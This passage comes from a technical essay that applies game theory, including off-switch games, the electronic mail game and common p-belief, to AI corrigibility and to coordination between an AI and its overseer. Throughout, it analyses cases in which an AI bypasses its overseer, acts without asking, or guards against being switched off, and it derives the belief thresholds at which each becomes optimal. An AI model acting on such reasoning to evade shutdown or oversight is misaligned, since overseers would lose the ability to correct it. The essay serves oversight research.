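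The problem remains even if all the facts of this game are common knowledge. The AI's decision to wait on M is a good one if the overseer will take waiting to mean M. She will do so if she thinks the AI means M by it, which depends on how she thinks the AI expects her to interpret it, and so on. The arithmetic is the same as in the two-sided shutdown game, but here the loss falls on both players, and either can avoid it by stopping the plan. Shared payoffs can protect a single best outcome against small errors in beliefs about the game, but they don't help the players choose between two equally good outcomes.

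In a third equilibrium, the AI always waits and the overseer always refuses, so both get a payoff of 0. This AI is useless, even though it counts as perfectly corrigible if judged by deferral alone.

An AI that doubts the convention in this example switches itself off, because running the plan loses money on average. If the plan made money on average, the AI would bypass the overseer instead. In one of Garber and colleagues' games, each side sees a number, 1 or 2, and running the plan has a payoff of 2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they match. Again there are two optimal pairs of strategies. In one, the AI acts alone on 1 and waits on 2, and the overseer agrees if she sees 1. The other reverses the numbers. The average payoff is 3/4 if both sides follow the same convention, 0 if they follow different ones, and 1/2 if the AI always acts. An AI that is less than two-thirds sure which convention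 the overseer follows should therefore always act without asking. The thresholds in both games are derivations, not published results. An overseer with the same doubts would have approved every plan anyway, so her expected payoff is the same, but she can no longer switch the AI off.

Cheap talk doesn't remove the difficulty by itself, because the overseer and the AI must also agree on what each message means. When Garber and colleagues call an optimal pair unique in a game with two messages, they mean unique up to swapping the messages. An overseer and an AI that share a language already have most of these conventions. For example, "The code is modern" leaves less room for a mismatch than a bare request for permission.

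### An overseer who ignores the signal

Garber and colleagues also consider an overseer who ignores the AI's decision to wait. She agrees if running the plan has a positive expected value given her own observation, and refuses if the value is negative. They give three reasons to study her. First, experiments on how people reason about each other suggest that many stop after a step or two. Second, her simple rule and the AI's best reply to it take little computation, whereas the optimal pair can be very hard to find, because deciding whether any pair reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Third, because she ignores everything the AI communicates, even by waiting, her case shows which results depend on communication.

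With such an overseer, the AI needs only first-order beliefs, since her decision doesn't depend on what she thinks of the AI. Private information alone is still enough to make the AI bypass her. In the File Deletion Game she makes the same choices as before, so the AI still runs legacy code without asking. The examples of the better-informed overseer and the less-informed AI also carry over unchanged.

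In the File Deletion Game, ignoring the signal in the AI's decision to wait even helps the overseer. The game has a second, worse equilibrium, in which the AI waits only on legacy code, the overseer agrees only on version 1.0, and the expected payoff is 3/4. An overseer who expected this equilibrium would have no reason to deviate from it. One who ignores the signal avoids it because she always refuses on version 1.0.

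In the L and M example, on the other hand, she refuses every time, and the two sides get 0 where a convention would have given them 1. She can also lose from learning more. Take three equally likely rows and two equally likely columns:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

If she can tell only whether she is in row 3, she agrees in the other two rows. The AI waits on A and switches itself off on B, and the expected payoff is 1/2. If she can tell all three rows apart, she refuses in row 2, where the average is −0.5, and the expected payoff falls to 1/3. If she knew that the AI waits only on A, she would agree in row 2 and the expected payoff would stay at 1/2.

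Emmons and colleagues describe a similar naivety, in which a person who reads 37 degrees on a thermometer assumes that the temperature is 37 degrees, not that an AI has set the display to tell her something. They show that even a well-meaning AI may have to hide one piece of information from a human to convey a more important one. A human who takes her observations at face value would miss what the AI was trying to convey.

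### A request nobody understands

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, works out how large a loss a misunderstood request can cause. The model extends *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), in which both sides have full information and simultaneously make their choices: the AI decides whether to ask, and the human decides whether she is willing to step in. In Tong's model, only the human knows her preferences, and only the AI knows how good its plan is.

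A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. The plan is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is failing. She puts the chance of a failing bracket at 30%, so she values the plan at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. She will step in only if that chance exceeds 430/1270, or about 34%. The robot's sensors show that the bracket is failing, but asking her lowers the payoff by 100. If she doesn't treat the request as evidence, she will let the plan go ahead whether or not the robot asks. The robot then gains nothing by asking, so it goes ahead without asking and the shelf falls.

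Now suppose both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator then stops the plan as soon as it asks, so her 30% estimate no longer matters. The robot is unsure whether she would mind the accident, and it should ask whenever it puts the probability that she would above 100/840, or about 12%. At the example's 50%, the shared protocol is worth an average of 96 more per proposal than never asking.

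The robot in this model can only act or ask. If it could also switch itself off, as the AI can in the game of Garber and colleagues, it would do better to switch off than to act, unless the other kind of operator stood to gain more than 840 from the plan. Some of the harm therefore comes from not giving the robot an option to switch itself off.

Tong also considers repeated play, in which the operator may learn from accidents. In the example she soon would, because a bad bracket leads to a fallen stack or a dropped item nine times out of ten. The robot can also make a request it knows she will ignore, so that she believes the next one. If the robot is patient enough, it does better this way than by never asking. But a request convinces her only if she knows that the robot asks exactly when there is a hazard, so by the second round they need the shared understanding they lacked in the first.

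A designer can also make the AI defer regardless of what it believes. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the AI five separate goals, weighted so that no gain on a lower-ranked goal can make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one. Deferring to the human comes first, and the task comes last. Such an AI waits whatever either side has observed and however unreliable the human is, so it needs no beliefs about her. In the File Deletion Game, this lowers the payoff from 7/4 to 1, and in the L and M example it leaves the overseer with no information to base her decision on. However, truthfulness is another of the five goals, and the AI can send messages. If it reports what it has seen and she understands the report, the payoff in both games is 2. The AI is guaranteed to wait even if the two sides misunderstand each other, but whether waiting helps the human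 still depends on their understanding each other.

### What other models take as known

The models differ in who holds the private information, and this largely settles how much the overseer has to know about the AI:

| Model | Private information | Assumed to be commonly known | What the overseer needs to know about the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garber and colleagues | Each side's observation | States, probabilities, payoffs and who observes what | Its policy, unless its observation is redundant |
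| Tong | Her preferences and the quality of the AI's plan | The probabilities of both | What a request means |
| Benavoli and colleagues | Her tastes and her slips | The AI's prior over her tastes, and how noisy her choices are | Nothing, if her tastes and slips fix her message |
| *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* | Which game the AIs are playing | In the examples with two cooperating AIs, their shared beliefs about the game and about her reliability | Nothing, since her strategy is fixed |

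Benavoli and colleagues use a signalling game, in which an informed player sends a message and an uninformed one responds. The overseer's message is a set of choices, for example between risottos with different amounts of butter. The AI estimates her tastes from these choices, then tries something new, sticks with what she has, or defers to her. If it defers, she makes the final choice but may make a mistake.

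The model here depends little on the common-knowledge assumption. The overseer's final choice depends on her preferences and her random slips, and in the basic version so does her message, so she never has to consider what the AI believes. The AI does need an accurate prior and an accurate idea of how erratic she is, or it will misread her. Benavoli and colleagues argue that if she can choose what message to send, honesty is her best policy because the AI is trying to give her what she wants, though they note that random slips can undermine this. The argument also relies on the AI reading her correctly. If she knew that the AI thought her more erratic than she is, she might do better to distort her message to compensate, which would require knowing the AI's prior. Benavoli and colleagues concede that a commonly known prior is unlikely in real applications.

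In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, two AIs each choose between two actions or ask a human to choose for them. The human always follows the same rule, on the grounds that a real person is unlikely to understand how an AI models the world. Corrigibility is defined as requiring the game to have only one equilibrium, in which both AIs ask the human. This is survival in the strong sense, and some of the examples meet it. If the AIs share a payoff and each has a best action that doesn't depend on what the other does, they ask a more reliable human more often. If they may instead be in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each one's best action depends on the other's, an AI sometimes asks less as the human becomes more reliable.

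Common knowledge also fails in an example where an AI defends a computer network and can ask a human for advice, but the attacker doesn't know that the human exists. The attacker plays as if it faced the defender alone, so the defender can estimate the attacker's strategy on that basis. A defender that is unsure of the relevant payoffs will ask a perfectly reliable human. It gains nothing by asking one who tosses a coin, and it never asks one who always picks the worse option. These conditions take the defender's estimate of the attacker's strategy as given, so they still apply if the attacker finds out about the human. The defender would then need a new estimate, which would depend on how much it thinks the attacker knows.

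## Many levels of knowledge are not enough: the electronic mail game

Tong's warehouse operator ignored a request because she did not know what it meant. Suppose instead that the overseer and the AI understand every message and never lie, but messages occasionally get lost. The two sides can confirm receipt, confirm the confirmation, and so on, until each knows that the other knows, to any finite depth. For an important class of payoffs, no number of these confirmations is as good as common knowledge.

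### Two generals and a messenger

Computer scientists were the first to study this problem. Jim Gray formalised it in 1978 to model machines that must act together within a fixed time over an unreliable channel, as databases often must. It was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable, according to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026).

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, describe two generals on opposite hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, and a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture him. General A sends word to attack at dawn. He won't attack unless he knows the message arrived, so General B sends a confirmation. B won't attack unless he knows the confirmation arrived, so A must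 confirm that too, and so on.

No number of messages is enough to guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some plan did guarantee one, and take the smallest number of delivered messages with which it works. That number cannot be zero, because B would then never have heard of the attack. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan never lets a general attack alone, the other general must attack even if the message did not arrive. The plan therefore works with one fewer message, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest.

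Halpern and Moses traced the difficulty to common knowledge. Under any plan that rules out a lone attack, a general who attacks knows that the other is attacking too, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end, so the attack is common knowledge when it happens. But each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge. They proved that if messages can always fail to arrive, a fact becomes common knowledge only if it would have become common knowledge with no messages delivered. For example, it can become common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, because generals who share a clock don't need a message to learn the time. The result also holds if every message eventually arrives but can take arbitrarily long.

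A finite number of levels is enough for some tasks, though not for the joint attack. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, several children have muddy foreheads, and each can see every forehead but their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether anyone can prove that their own forehead is muddy. If two are muddy, both answer no the first time. Each then realises that the other must have seen a second muddy forehead, so both answer yes the second time. Two muddy children need two levels of knowledge that somebody is muddy, and *k* muddy children need *k* levels.

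An overseer and an AI might want a protocol that meets three demands, adapted from Morris and Shin's *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (1996): neither side cooperates when their aims conflict, neither ever cooperates alone, and both sometimes cooperate. If the overseer can learn that their aims are compatible only from unreliable messages, no protocol meets all three. However, Halpern points out in *A computer scientist looks at game theory* that the coordinated attack problem assumes the generals have no initial plan to attack. Two sides that cooperate until they hear otherwise need no messages to begin, but an overseer who requires evidence before trusting an AI can't start that way.

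Guaranteeing that nobody ever cooperates alone is demanding, and Halpern and Moses note that coordination with high probability is achievable. Morris and Shin worked out the best plan for generals who maximise a common payoff. The general who knows that the enemy is unprepared attacks, and the other attacks if he receives even one message. In the corrigibility case, the AI defers whenever the aims are compatible, and the overseer trusts it once she has evidence that they are. If 1% of messages get lost, this plan fails in only 1% of the cases where the aims are compatible. However, this assumes that both sides are certain to carry out their parts, which they may not be.

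### The shutdown game by email

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein studied a game in which each player decides independently after seeing which messages have arrived. The players communicate by email, so economists call it the electronic mail game. The application to the two-sided shutdown game is derived from his mathematics.

The shutdown game now has two possible states, because the AI's aims may be compatible with the overseer's (state *b*) or in conflict with them (state *a*). In state *b*, the payoffs are the earlier ones with a gain of *M* in place of 1 and a loss of *L* in place of 2:

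| State *b* | Trust | Restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | *M*, *M* | −*L*, 0 |
| Guard | 0, −*L* | 0, 0 |

In state *a*, a side that cooperates loses *L* whatever the other does, and a side that refuses gets 0. (Rubinstein's own version also pays both players *M* when both refuse in state *a*, which gives a player who is unsure of the state a further reason to refuse.)

The AI learns which state it is in, and the overseer does not. In state *b*, the AI's system automatically sends her evidence that the aims are compatible. Her system automatically confirms receipt, the AI's system confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost, which happens to each one with probability ε. In state *a* there is no evidence to send. Neither side can forge a message or withhold one, which is generous to the overseer. If the probability of conflict is δ, the possible outcomes are:

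| Messages sent by the AI and the overseer | What happened | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | The aims conflict | δ |
| 1, 0 | The evidence got lost | (1 − δ)ε |
| 1, 1 | The evidence arrived, the confirmation got lost | (1 − δ)(1 − ε)ε |
| 2, 1 | The confirmation arrived, the AI's reply got lost | (1 − δ)(1 − ε)²ε |
| … | … | … |

Each side sees only how many messages its own system has sent. The AI can't tell (1, 0) from (1, 1), or (2, 1) from (2, 2). The overseer can't tell (0, 0) from (1, 0), or (1, 1) from (2, 1). A chain of these indistinguishable pairs links every outcome in the table to (0, 0), where the aims conflict. So by Aumann's definition, the compatibility of the aims is never common knowledge.

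### How cooperation unravels

Let ε be 0.01, δ be 0.05, *M* be 2 and *L* be 3.

1. The overseer has received no evidence. Either the aims conflict or the evidence got lost. The probability of conflict is δ/(δ + (1 − δ)ε), or 84%. Even if a compatible AI were certain to defer, trusting would be worth at most 0.16 × 2 − 0.84 × 3, or about −2.2. She restricts.

2. The AI has sent its evidence and received no confirmation. Either the evidence got lost, with probability ε, or the evidence arrived and the confirmation got lost, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The probability that the evidence got lost is therefore

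 *z* = ε/(ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε)

This probability is always above one half, and here it is about 50.25%. If the evidence got lost, the overseer restricts, by step 1. Deferring is therefore worth at most (1 − *z*)*M* − *zL*, or about −0.51, to the AI, so it guards.

3. The overseer has the evidence but has received no reply to her confirmation. Either the confirmation got lost, in which case the AI guards, as step 2 showed, or the AI's reply got lost. The probability that the confirmation got lost is again *z*, so trusting is worth at most −0.51. She restricts, although she knows that the aims are compatible.

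4. The AI has received one confirmation and nothing since. Either its reply got lost, in which case the overseer restricts, as step 3 showed, or her next confirmation got lost. The probability of the first is *z* once more, and the AI guards.

The same calculation applies after every further message, so the AI always guards and the overseer always restricts. If 1% of messages are lost, an average of 99 arrive before the exchange ends, and at least ten arrive about 90% of the time. In those cases both sides know that their aims are compatible, and each knows that the other knows, through many levels. They still don't cooperate, although both would be better off if they did.

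A more reliable channel doesn't help, because ε almost cancels out of *z*. Before it sends anything, the AI gives its evidence a 99% chance of arriving. But if no confirmation comes, it knows that either the evidence or the confirmation was lost. The evidence is slightly more likely to be the lost message, since her system sends a confirmation only if the evidence arrives.

Each step of the proof removes an option that could not be a best reply, given the options already removed, so Guard and Restrict are the only rationalizable choices. This result does not require the two sides to predict each other correctly, but it does require the payoffs, the protocol, the loss rate and each side's rationality to be common knowledge. An AI that has received 50 confirmations reaches its conclusion at step 102, and the proof does not establish whether anyone actually reasons that far.

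How troubling this is depends on whether a long exchange of confirmations is close to common knowledge. Rubinstein thought that, intuitively, it is. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) also presents the opposing view, that a small chance of loss ε does not make the situation close to one where ε is zero. If messages never get lost, either the aims conflict or the exchange goes on forever. With any chance of loss, however small, there are infinitely many possible outcomes, linked in a chain back to conflict. On either view, the number of confirmations is a poor measure of how safe it is for an AI to defer or for an overseer to trust it.

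### What the result depends on

Unravelling requires cooperation to be a bad bet at steps 2 and onwards, which means *zL* > (1 − *z*)*M*. Since *z* is 1/(2 − ε) and 1 − *z* is (1 − ε)/(2 − ε), this simplifies to

*L* > (1 − ε)*M*

The loss from cooperating alone must therefore be at least about as large as the gain from cooperating together. Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022), in *Rubinstein's Proof*, use a gain of 2 and a loss of 4, so cooperating at the margin lowers the expected payoff by more than 1, however small ε is.

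With a gain of 3 and a loss of 2, the AI needs only 40% confidence that the overseer will trust it. Without a confirmation it still has 49.7%, so cooperating has an expected value of about +0.49. In one equilibrium, the AI therefore defers whenever the aims are compatible, and the overseer trusts it whenever the evidence arrives. Mutual refusal is also an equilibrium, so the guarantee holds only in the weak sense.

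The argument also needs state *a* as a starting point. If guarding were never the AI's best choice, an overseer who had heard nothing would have no reason to restrict, and step 2 would not follow. The risk of conflict can be small, however. Morris and Shin showed that the argument works for any positive risk if the channel is reliable enough, although Rubinstein made conflict the more likely state and Vanderschraaf and Sillari give it a probability of 51%. Step 1 requires δ*L* > (1 − δ)ε*M*. With *M* = 2, *L* = 3 and 1% of messages lost, any risk of conflict above about 0.7% is enough.

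Oddly, this means that a less reliable channel can sustain trust where a more reliable one can't. Suppose the risk of conflict is 5% and the channel loses 30% of messages instead of 1%. An overseer who has heard nothing now puts the probability of conflict at only 15%, so if compatible AIs defer, trusting is worth about +1.25 to her. There is then an equilibrium in which she trusts every AI and every compatible AI defers. This equilibrium fails when the channel loses only 1% of messages, because hearing nothing is then much stronger evidence of conflict. The drawback of the equilibrium is that she also trusts the 5% of AIs whose aims conflict with hers.

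The other essential feature is that the loss falls on whichever side cooperated alone. If both sides shared it, cooperation could survive, as it can in games with shared payoffs. The two losses need not be equal, but cooperation unravels only if both exceed (1 − ε)*M*. Suppose the gain *M* is 2, but an AI that defers while restricted loses only 1. Deferring without a confirmation is then worth up to +0.49, so the AI can defer whenever the aims are compatible. An overseer who has the evidence knows this and can trust the AI safely, however much she would lose by trusting one that guards. Cooperation then fails only in the 1% of cases in which the evidence gets lost. In those cases the AI defers while she restricts, and she loses nothing.

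Changing the AI's payoffs is probably the most useful intervention, because designers have more control over them than over the overseer's. If the AI slightly preferred deferring even when restricted, it would defer in state *b* whatever it expected the overseer to do, and cooperation would be the only predicted outcome once the evidence arrived. Nayebi's ranking of goals, which puts deference above the task, is one way to build in this preference, but it is a much stronger requirement than making the AI's loss small.

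Morris and Shin identify one more condition, which is that the players must be free to decide after the messages arrive. If they could bind themselves in advance to the simple plan, in which the AI defers whenever the aims are compatible and the overseer trusts on receiving the evidence, they would almost always coordinate even with different objectives. A designer might be able to bind the AI by fixing its policy before deployment. With *M* = 2 and *L* = 3, an overseer who has the evidence then needs 60% confidence that the AI will follow that policy. She can check this by testing the AI, and the number of confirmations it has received no longer matters.

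The coordination problem also disappears if the overseer's choice is fixed. Overman and Bayati recover the original off-switch game from their model by assuming that the human always oversees.

### Shorter exchanges

Rubinstein also considered a version in which the exchange stops after a fixed number of messages. Cooperation then becomes possible again, because whoever sends the last message does not expect a reply and, hearing none, still believes with probability 1 − ε that the message arrived.

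If the only message is the evidence, the AI defers in state *b* if (1 − ε)*M* ≥ ε*L*. With a gain of 2 and a loss of 3, this holds if the channel loses at most 40% of messages. If the overseer's system also sends one confirmation, an AI that hasn't received it guards, for the reason given in step 2. The overseer can still trust when she receives the evidence, because her confirmation will probably arrive and the AI will then defer. In general, when *L* is large enough to prevent cooperation in an unlimited exchange, both sides cooperate in an exchange limited to *N* messages only if all *N* arrive, which has probability (1 − ε)^*N*. If the last message is lost, its sender cooperates alone.

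The payoffs below are averages for compatible aims with ε = 0.01, *M* = 2 and *L* = 3. Mutual refusal is always an equilibrium, so the payoffs in all but the last row depend on the two sides reaching the cooperative equilibrium instead.

| Maximum number of messages | Chance that both cooperate | Who may cooperate alone | AI's payoff | Overseer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | AI | 1.95 | 1.98 |
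| 2 | 98% | Overseer | 1.96 | 1.93 |
| 3 | 97% | AI | 1.91 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 90% | Overseer | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| 100 | 37% | Overseer | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| No limit | 0% | Nobody | 0 | 0 |

The overseer does best with one message, while the AI does best with two because the second, a confirmation, shifts the risk of cooperating alone from the AI to the overseer. The AI prefers the second message exactly when *L* > (1 − ε)*M*, which is also the condition for cooperation to unravel in endless exchanges.

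An overseer concerned with safety has a stronger reason to prefer a single message than the small difference in payoffs suggests. If that message gets lost, she restricts an AI that has left its off switch working, whereas a lost confirmation leaves her trusting an AI that is guarding against her.

### Designing a confirmation protocol

Under these payoffs, each automatic confirmation that both sides expect makes cooperation between an AI and its overseer less likely, even though an engineer might reasonably add it to make a handover safer. This is because each confirmation is another message that might not arrive, and somebody then has to interpret its absence. Morris and Shin say that generals would be "exceptionally foolish" to use the endless protocol.

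The players may be able to avoid this breakdown themselves if they can choose what to send. In *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, Binmore and Samuelson (2001) made messages voluntary and costly. Their game has one equilibrium in which the informed player sends one message and the two coordinate whenever it arrives, and another in which the players ignore messages, so letting them choose does not ensure a good outcome. Morris (2002) concludes more cautiously that the breakdown may persist even when players decide strategically whether to communicate. An overseer who can set the protocol has no reason to leave messaging up to the players.

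Sending the same message several times can also restore cooperation, but only if it makes the evidence sufficiently more reliable than the confirmations. Suppose the evidence gets lost with probability ε₁ and a confirmation with probability ε₂. An AI that has received no confirmation then guards only if ε₁*L* > (1 − ε₁)ε₂*M*. If the AI's system sends three copies of the evidence over independent links, each losing 1% of messages, all three get lost about once in a million times. If the overseer's system sends only one copy of each confirmation, an AI that receives none is still 99.99% sure that the overseer has the evidence, so it can defer. If her system also sends three copies of every confirmation, the AI's confidence drops back to about 50% and cooperation unravels again.

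Another option is a relay that informs both sides at once. Liang sets an exercise about two spies who each report to a server if the coast is clear at their location. When the server has both reports, it notifies both spies, both reply, and so on. An overseer and an AI could use a shared server this way, each reporting that its own conditions for cooperation hold. If one side has heard from the server once but not a second time, one of four messages was probably lost: the server's first notice to the other side, the other side's reply, its own reply, or the server's second notice to it. These are about equally likely, and the other side has heard nothing from the server only if the first notice was lost. The chance that the other side refuses is therefore about a quarter instead of a half, and cooperation unravels only if the loss is more than three times the gain. With a gain of 1 and a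 loss of 2, cooperation is impossible with direct messages and endless confirmations but possible with the relay.

AI developers may need to coordinate several people or several AIs, and the results for groups larger than two are mixed. De Jaegher (2015), in *Beneficial Long Communication in the Multi-Player Electronic Mail Game*, confirms that with two players, making more confirmations available makes joint action less likely. With more than two, it can help if the players settle on an equilibrium that requires only a few of the confirmations. Coles and Shorrer, in *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game*, found that players may also be able to coordinate if their messages tend to arrive or fail together, because a player who receives nothing can then better judge what went wrong. In Morris's analysis, though, coordination still breaks down in larger groups whose members meet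 publicly but never all at once. An oversight team that briefs its members in separate meetings would be such a group.

Even a channel that never loses a message can cause problems if nobody knows how long delivery takes. Morris and Shin give an example in which a single message arrives either at once or after *d* seconds, with equal probability, and the two sides' clocks are not synchronised. In the shutdown version, both sides earn *M* per second while both cooperate, and a side that cooperates alone loses *L* per second. The AI plans to start deferring *x* seconds after it sends the evidence, and the overseer plans to start trusting *y* seconds after she receives it.

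At *y* seconds after sending the evidence, the AI gives only a 50% chance that the overseer has started. If *L* is larger than *M*, deferring has a negative expected payoff until the AI can be sure, so it waits until *y* + *d*. The overseer reasons in the same way. The evidence may have reached her at once, so she can't be sure that the AI has started until *x* seconds after she receives it, and she waits until then. An equilibrium would require *x* = *y* + *d* and *y* = *x*, which is impossible if *d* is above zero, so neither side ever starts.

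Synchronised clocks solve this version of the problem. If the evidence includes a starting time later than the slowest possible delivery, then at that time both sides know that the message has arrived, and each knows that the other knows. The arrival becomes common knowledge without any confirmation.

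## Common p-belief: how much shared confidence cooperation needs

In the electronic mail game, an overseer and an AI can have many levels of knowledge and still be unable to cooperate. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces "knows" with "believes with probability at least *p*" at every level. The value of *p* then describes how close two players are to common knowledge, and is a better measure than the number of levels.

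### From knowledge to p-belief

A player *p*-believes an event if it assigns the event a probability of at least *p*, given what it has seen. In the notation used earlier for knowledge, player *i* *p*-believes *E* at state ω when P(*E* | *H*ᵢ(ω)) ≥ *p*. An event is common *p*-belief when both players *p*-believe it, both *p*-believe that both *p*-believe it, and so on without end.

An event is *p*-evident if both players *p*-believe it whenever it happens. Monderer and Samet proved that *E* is common *p*-belief at a state exactly when that state belongs to some *p*-evident event throughout which both players *p*-believe *E*. As with Aumann's definition of common knowledge, we can therefore find one such event instead of checking infinitely many levels.

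In the diagnostic example, the overseer is certain that a report of a working switch has arrived whenever one does. If 10% of reports get lost, an AI with a working switch gives the report a 90% probability of arriving, so its arrival is a 0.9-evident event. Whenever the report arrives, both sides know that the switch works, so this fact is common 0.9-belief, although it is never common knowledge. If 40% of reports get lost, the level of common belief drops to 0.6. Cooperation required a level of 2/3, so the two sides could cooperate when 10% of reports were lost but not when 40% were.

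### What cooperation requires

The threshold of 2/3 came from a gain of 1 and a loss of 2. With a gain of *M* and a loss of *L*, the same calculation makes cooperating a best reply when the probability *p* of the other's cooperating satisfies

*p* ≥ *L*/(*M* + *L*)

Economists call a pair of actions *p*-dominant if each action is a best reply whenever the player taking it assigns probability at least *p* to the other player taking the other action. The pair (Defer, Trust) is *p*-dominant for every *p* of at least *L*/(*M* + *L*).

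If these payoffs hold throughout some *p*-evident event, with *p* at or above the threshold, then there is an equilibrium in which both sides cooperate whenever the event happens. Suppose each side cooperates whenever it *p*-believes the event. An AI that *p*-believes the event gives probability at least *p* to the overseer *p*-believing it too, so deferring is a best reply. By the same reasoning, cooperating is a best reply for the overseer. In all other cases, they can play any equilibrium consistent with this.

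Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, proved a converse for games in which each player sometimes finds that it should refuse whatever the other does, as an AI with conflicting aims should. In these games, a player can rationally cooperate only if it *p*-believes that it is common *p*-belief that neither player is in that position. Common *p*-belief therefore determines when cooperation is possible in a two-action game like this one.

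Monderer and Samet's theorem covers games with any finite number of actions. If it is very likely that a game's payoffs are common *p*-belief, with *p* close to 1, then for every Nash equilibrium of that game the players have an approximate equilibrium in which they behave nearly the same way. In this approximate equilibrium, no player, whatever it has seen, could gain more than a small amount by switching actions. If the original equilibrium is strict, meaning that anyone who deviates alone does worse, the new one can be exact. According to Oyama's 2018 lecture notes, *Review on Common Beliefs*, the result for strict equilibria does not require a common prior.

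The two-sided shutdown game has two equilibria in which neither side randomises, cooperation and mutual refusal, and both are strict. Both therefore survive when very high common *p*-belief replaces common knowledge, so the guarantee holds only in the weak sense.

### The email game again

In the email game, the AI's evidence and each later confirmation get lost with probability ε. When the evidence arrives, the compatibility of the aims is common *p*-belief for *p* up to

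(1 − ε)/(2 − ε)

and no higher, however many confirmations follow. This is just under one half, or about 0.497 with ε = 0.01.

To see why, we can order the possible outcomes by how many messages the two systems have sent. For any event made up of outcomes in which the aims are compatible, one of the players cannot tell the event's earliest outcome from the outcome just before it, which lies outside the event. If that player is waiting for a confirmation, it gives the event a probability of at most (1 − ε)/(2 − ε), because the earlier message is slightly more likely to have been lost than the later one. If the player is an overseer who has received no evidence, her probability is even lower, at 16% in the running example. So no such event is *p*-evident for any *p* above (1 − ε)/(2 − ε). The event that the evidence arrives is *p*-evident at exactly that value.

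Cooperation is possible when the threshold *L*/(*M* + *L*) is at most (1 − ε)/(2 − ε). This simplifies to *L* ≤ (1 − ε)*M*, the same condition as in the step-by-step argument.

The table shows how the value depends on the protocol if 5% of AIs have conflicting aims and the channel loses 1% of messages. The values are derived from the definition.

| Maximum number of messages | Highest *p* at which compatibility is common *p*-belief | Share of compatible cases in which this holds |
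|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 2 | 0.99 | 98% |
| No limit | 0.497 | 99% |

With no messages, the overseer is 95% sure that the aims are compatible, and a compatible AI knows this. An endless exchange of messages gives both sides more information but lowers the level of common *p*-belief to about half. Morris finds it striking that better information can reduce common *p*-belief. Having no messages is still not a good policy for the overseer, because she would then also trust AIs whose aims conflict with hers.

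### Two weaker kinds of shared belief

Iterated *p*-belief and weak common *p*-belief also put probabilities into the definition of common knowledge. An event is iterated *p*-belief if the AI *p*-believes it, *p*-believes that the overseer *p*-believes it, *p*-believes that she *p*-believes that the AI *p*-believes it, and so on, with a matching chain that starts from the overseer. An event is weak common *p*-belief if it is common *p*-belief given what the players know, or would be if they ignored some of it. Both notions coincide with common *p*-belief when *p* is 1. Morris shows that the three can differ for smaller *p* with an example, adapted here to an off switch.

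There are six equally likely states, and the switch works in states 1, 2 and 3. The AI's partition is {1, 2}, {3}, {4}, {5, 6}, so it always knows whether the switch works. The overseer's partition is {1, 3, 4}, {2, 5, 6}, so in states 1, 3 and 4 she believes with probability 2/3 that the switch works, and in the other states with probability 1/3. In this example, *p* is 0.6.

- Common 0.6-belief holds nowhere. Both sides 0.6-believe that the switch works in states 1 and 3. In state 1, however, the AI cannot rule out state 2, where the overseer doubts the switch, so it gives only 1/2 to their both believing. That leaves state 3, to which the overseer never gives more than 1/3.
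- Iterated 0.6-belief holds in state 3. There the AI knows that the switch works and that the overseer 0.6-believes it. She gives 2/3 to the AI's believing that the switch works (states 1 and 3) and 2/3 to the AI's believing that she believes it (states 3 and 4). Higher levels repeat the same sets of states.
- Weak common 0.6-belief holds in states 1, 3 and 4. Suppose the AI noticed only whether the state was one of the first four. It would then give 3/4 to a working switch and 3/4 to the overseer's being in {1, 3, 4}, which is enough. In state 4 the switch is actually broken, and the AI has to ignore this for the condition to hold.

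In state 3, the overseer assigns probability 2/3 to each of two facts about the AI's beliefs but only 1/3 to both being true. By contrast, anyone who knows two facts also knows that both are true.

Iterated *p*-belief matters when two sides keep adjusting to each other. Suppose an overseer and an AI's developer each start with a policy for when to cooperate, and repeatedly replace it with the best reply to the other's last policy. Morris proved that both sides always cooperate in a given state exactly when the events in which they initially planned to cooperate are iterated *p*-belief there, with *p* equal to the threshold.

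Iterated *p*-belief does not make cooperation an equilibrium. Morris constructed a case in which the normal payoffs, a gain of 9 and a loss of 10, are almost certainly iterated *p*-belief for a *p* as close to 1 as one likes, but nobody ever cooperates. The threshold for cooperating with these payoffs is 10/19, or about 53%. The construction is far from realistic, because it needs about 5 × 10¹³²¹³ states to make an event iterated 0.999-belief 99.9% of the time but never common 0.501-belief. Morris could prove only that at least nine states are necessary. For any fixed number of states, a high enough level of iterated belief does guarantee common *p*-belief.

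### How far a small doubt can spread

A designer may be able to estimate how often something goes wrong, but not what each side believes about the other at every level. Kajii and Morris (1995), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, worked out when the first estimate is enough. Let *F* be an event that consists of one condition the AI can check and one the overseer can check, such as "the AI finds its switch working and the overseer finds her console working". If the two share a prior and *r* is below one half, then

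P(*C*ʳ*F*) ≥ 1 − (1 − P(*F*)) · (1 − *r*)/(1 − 2*r*)

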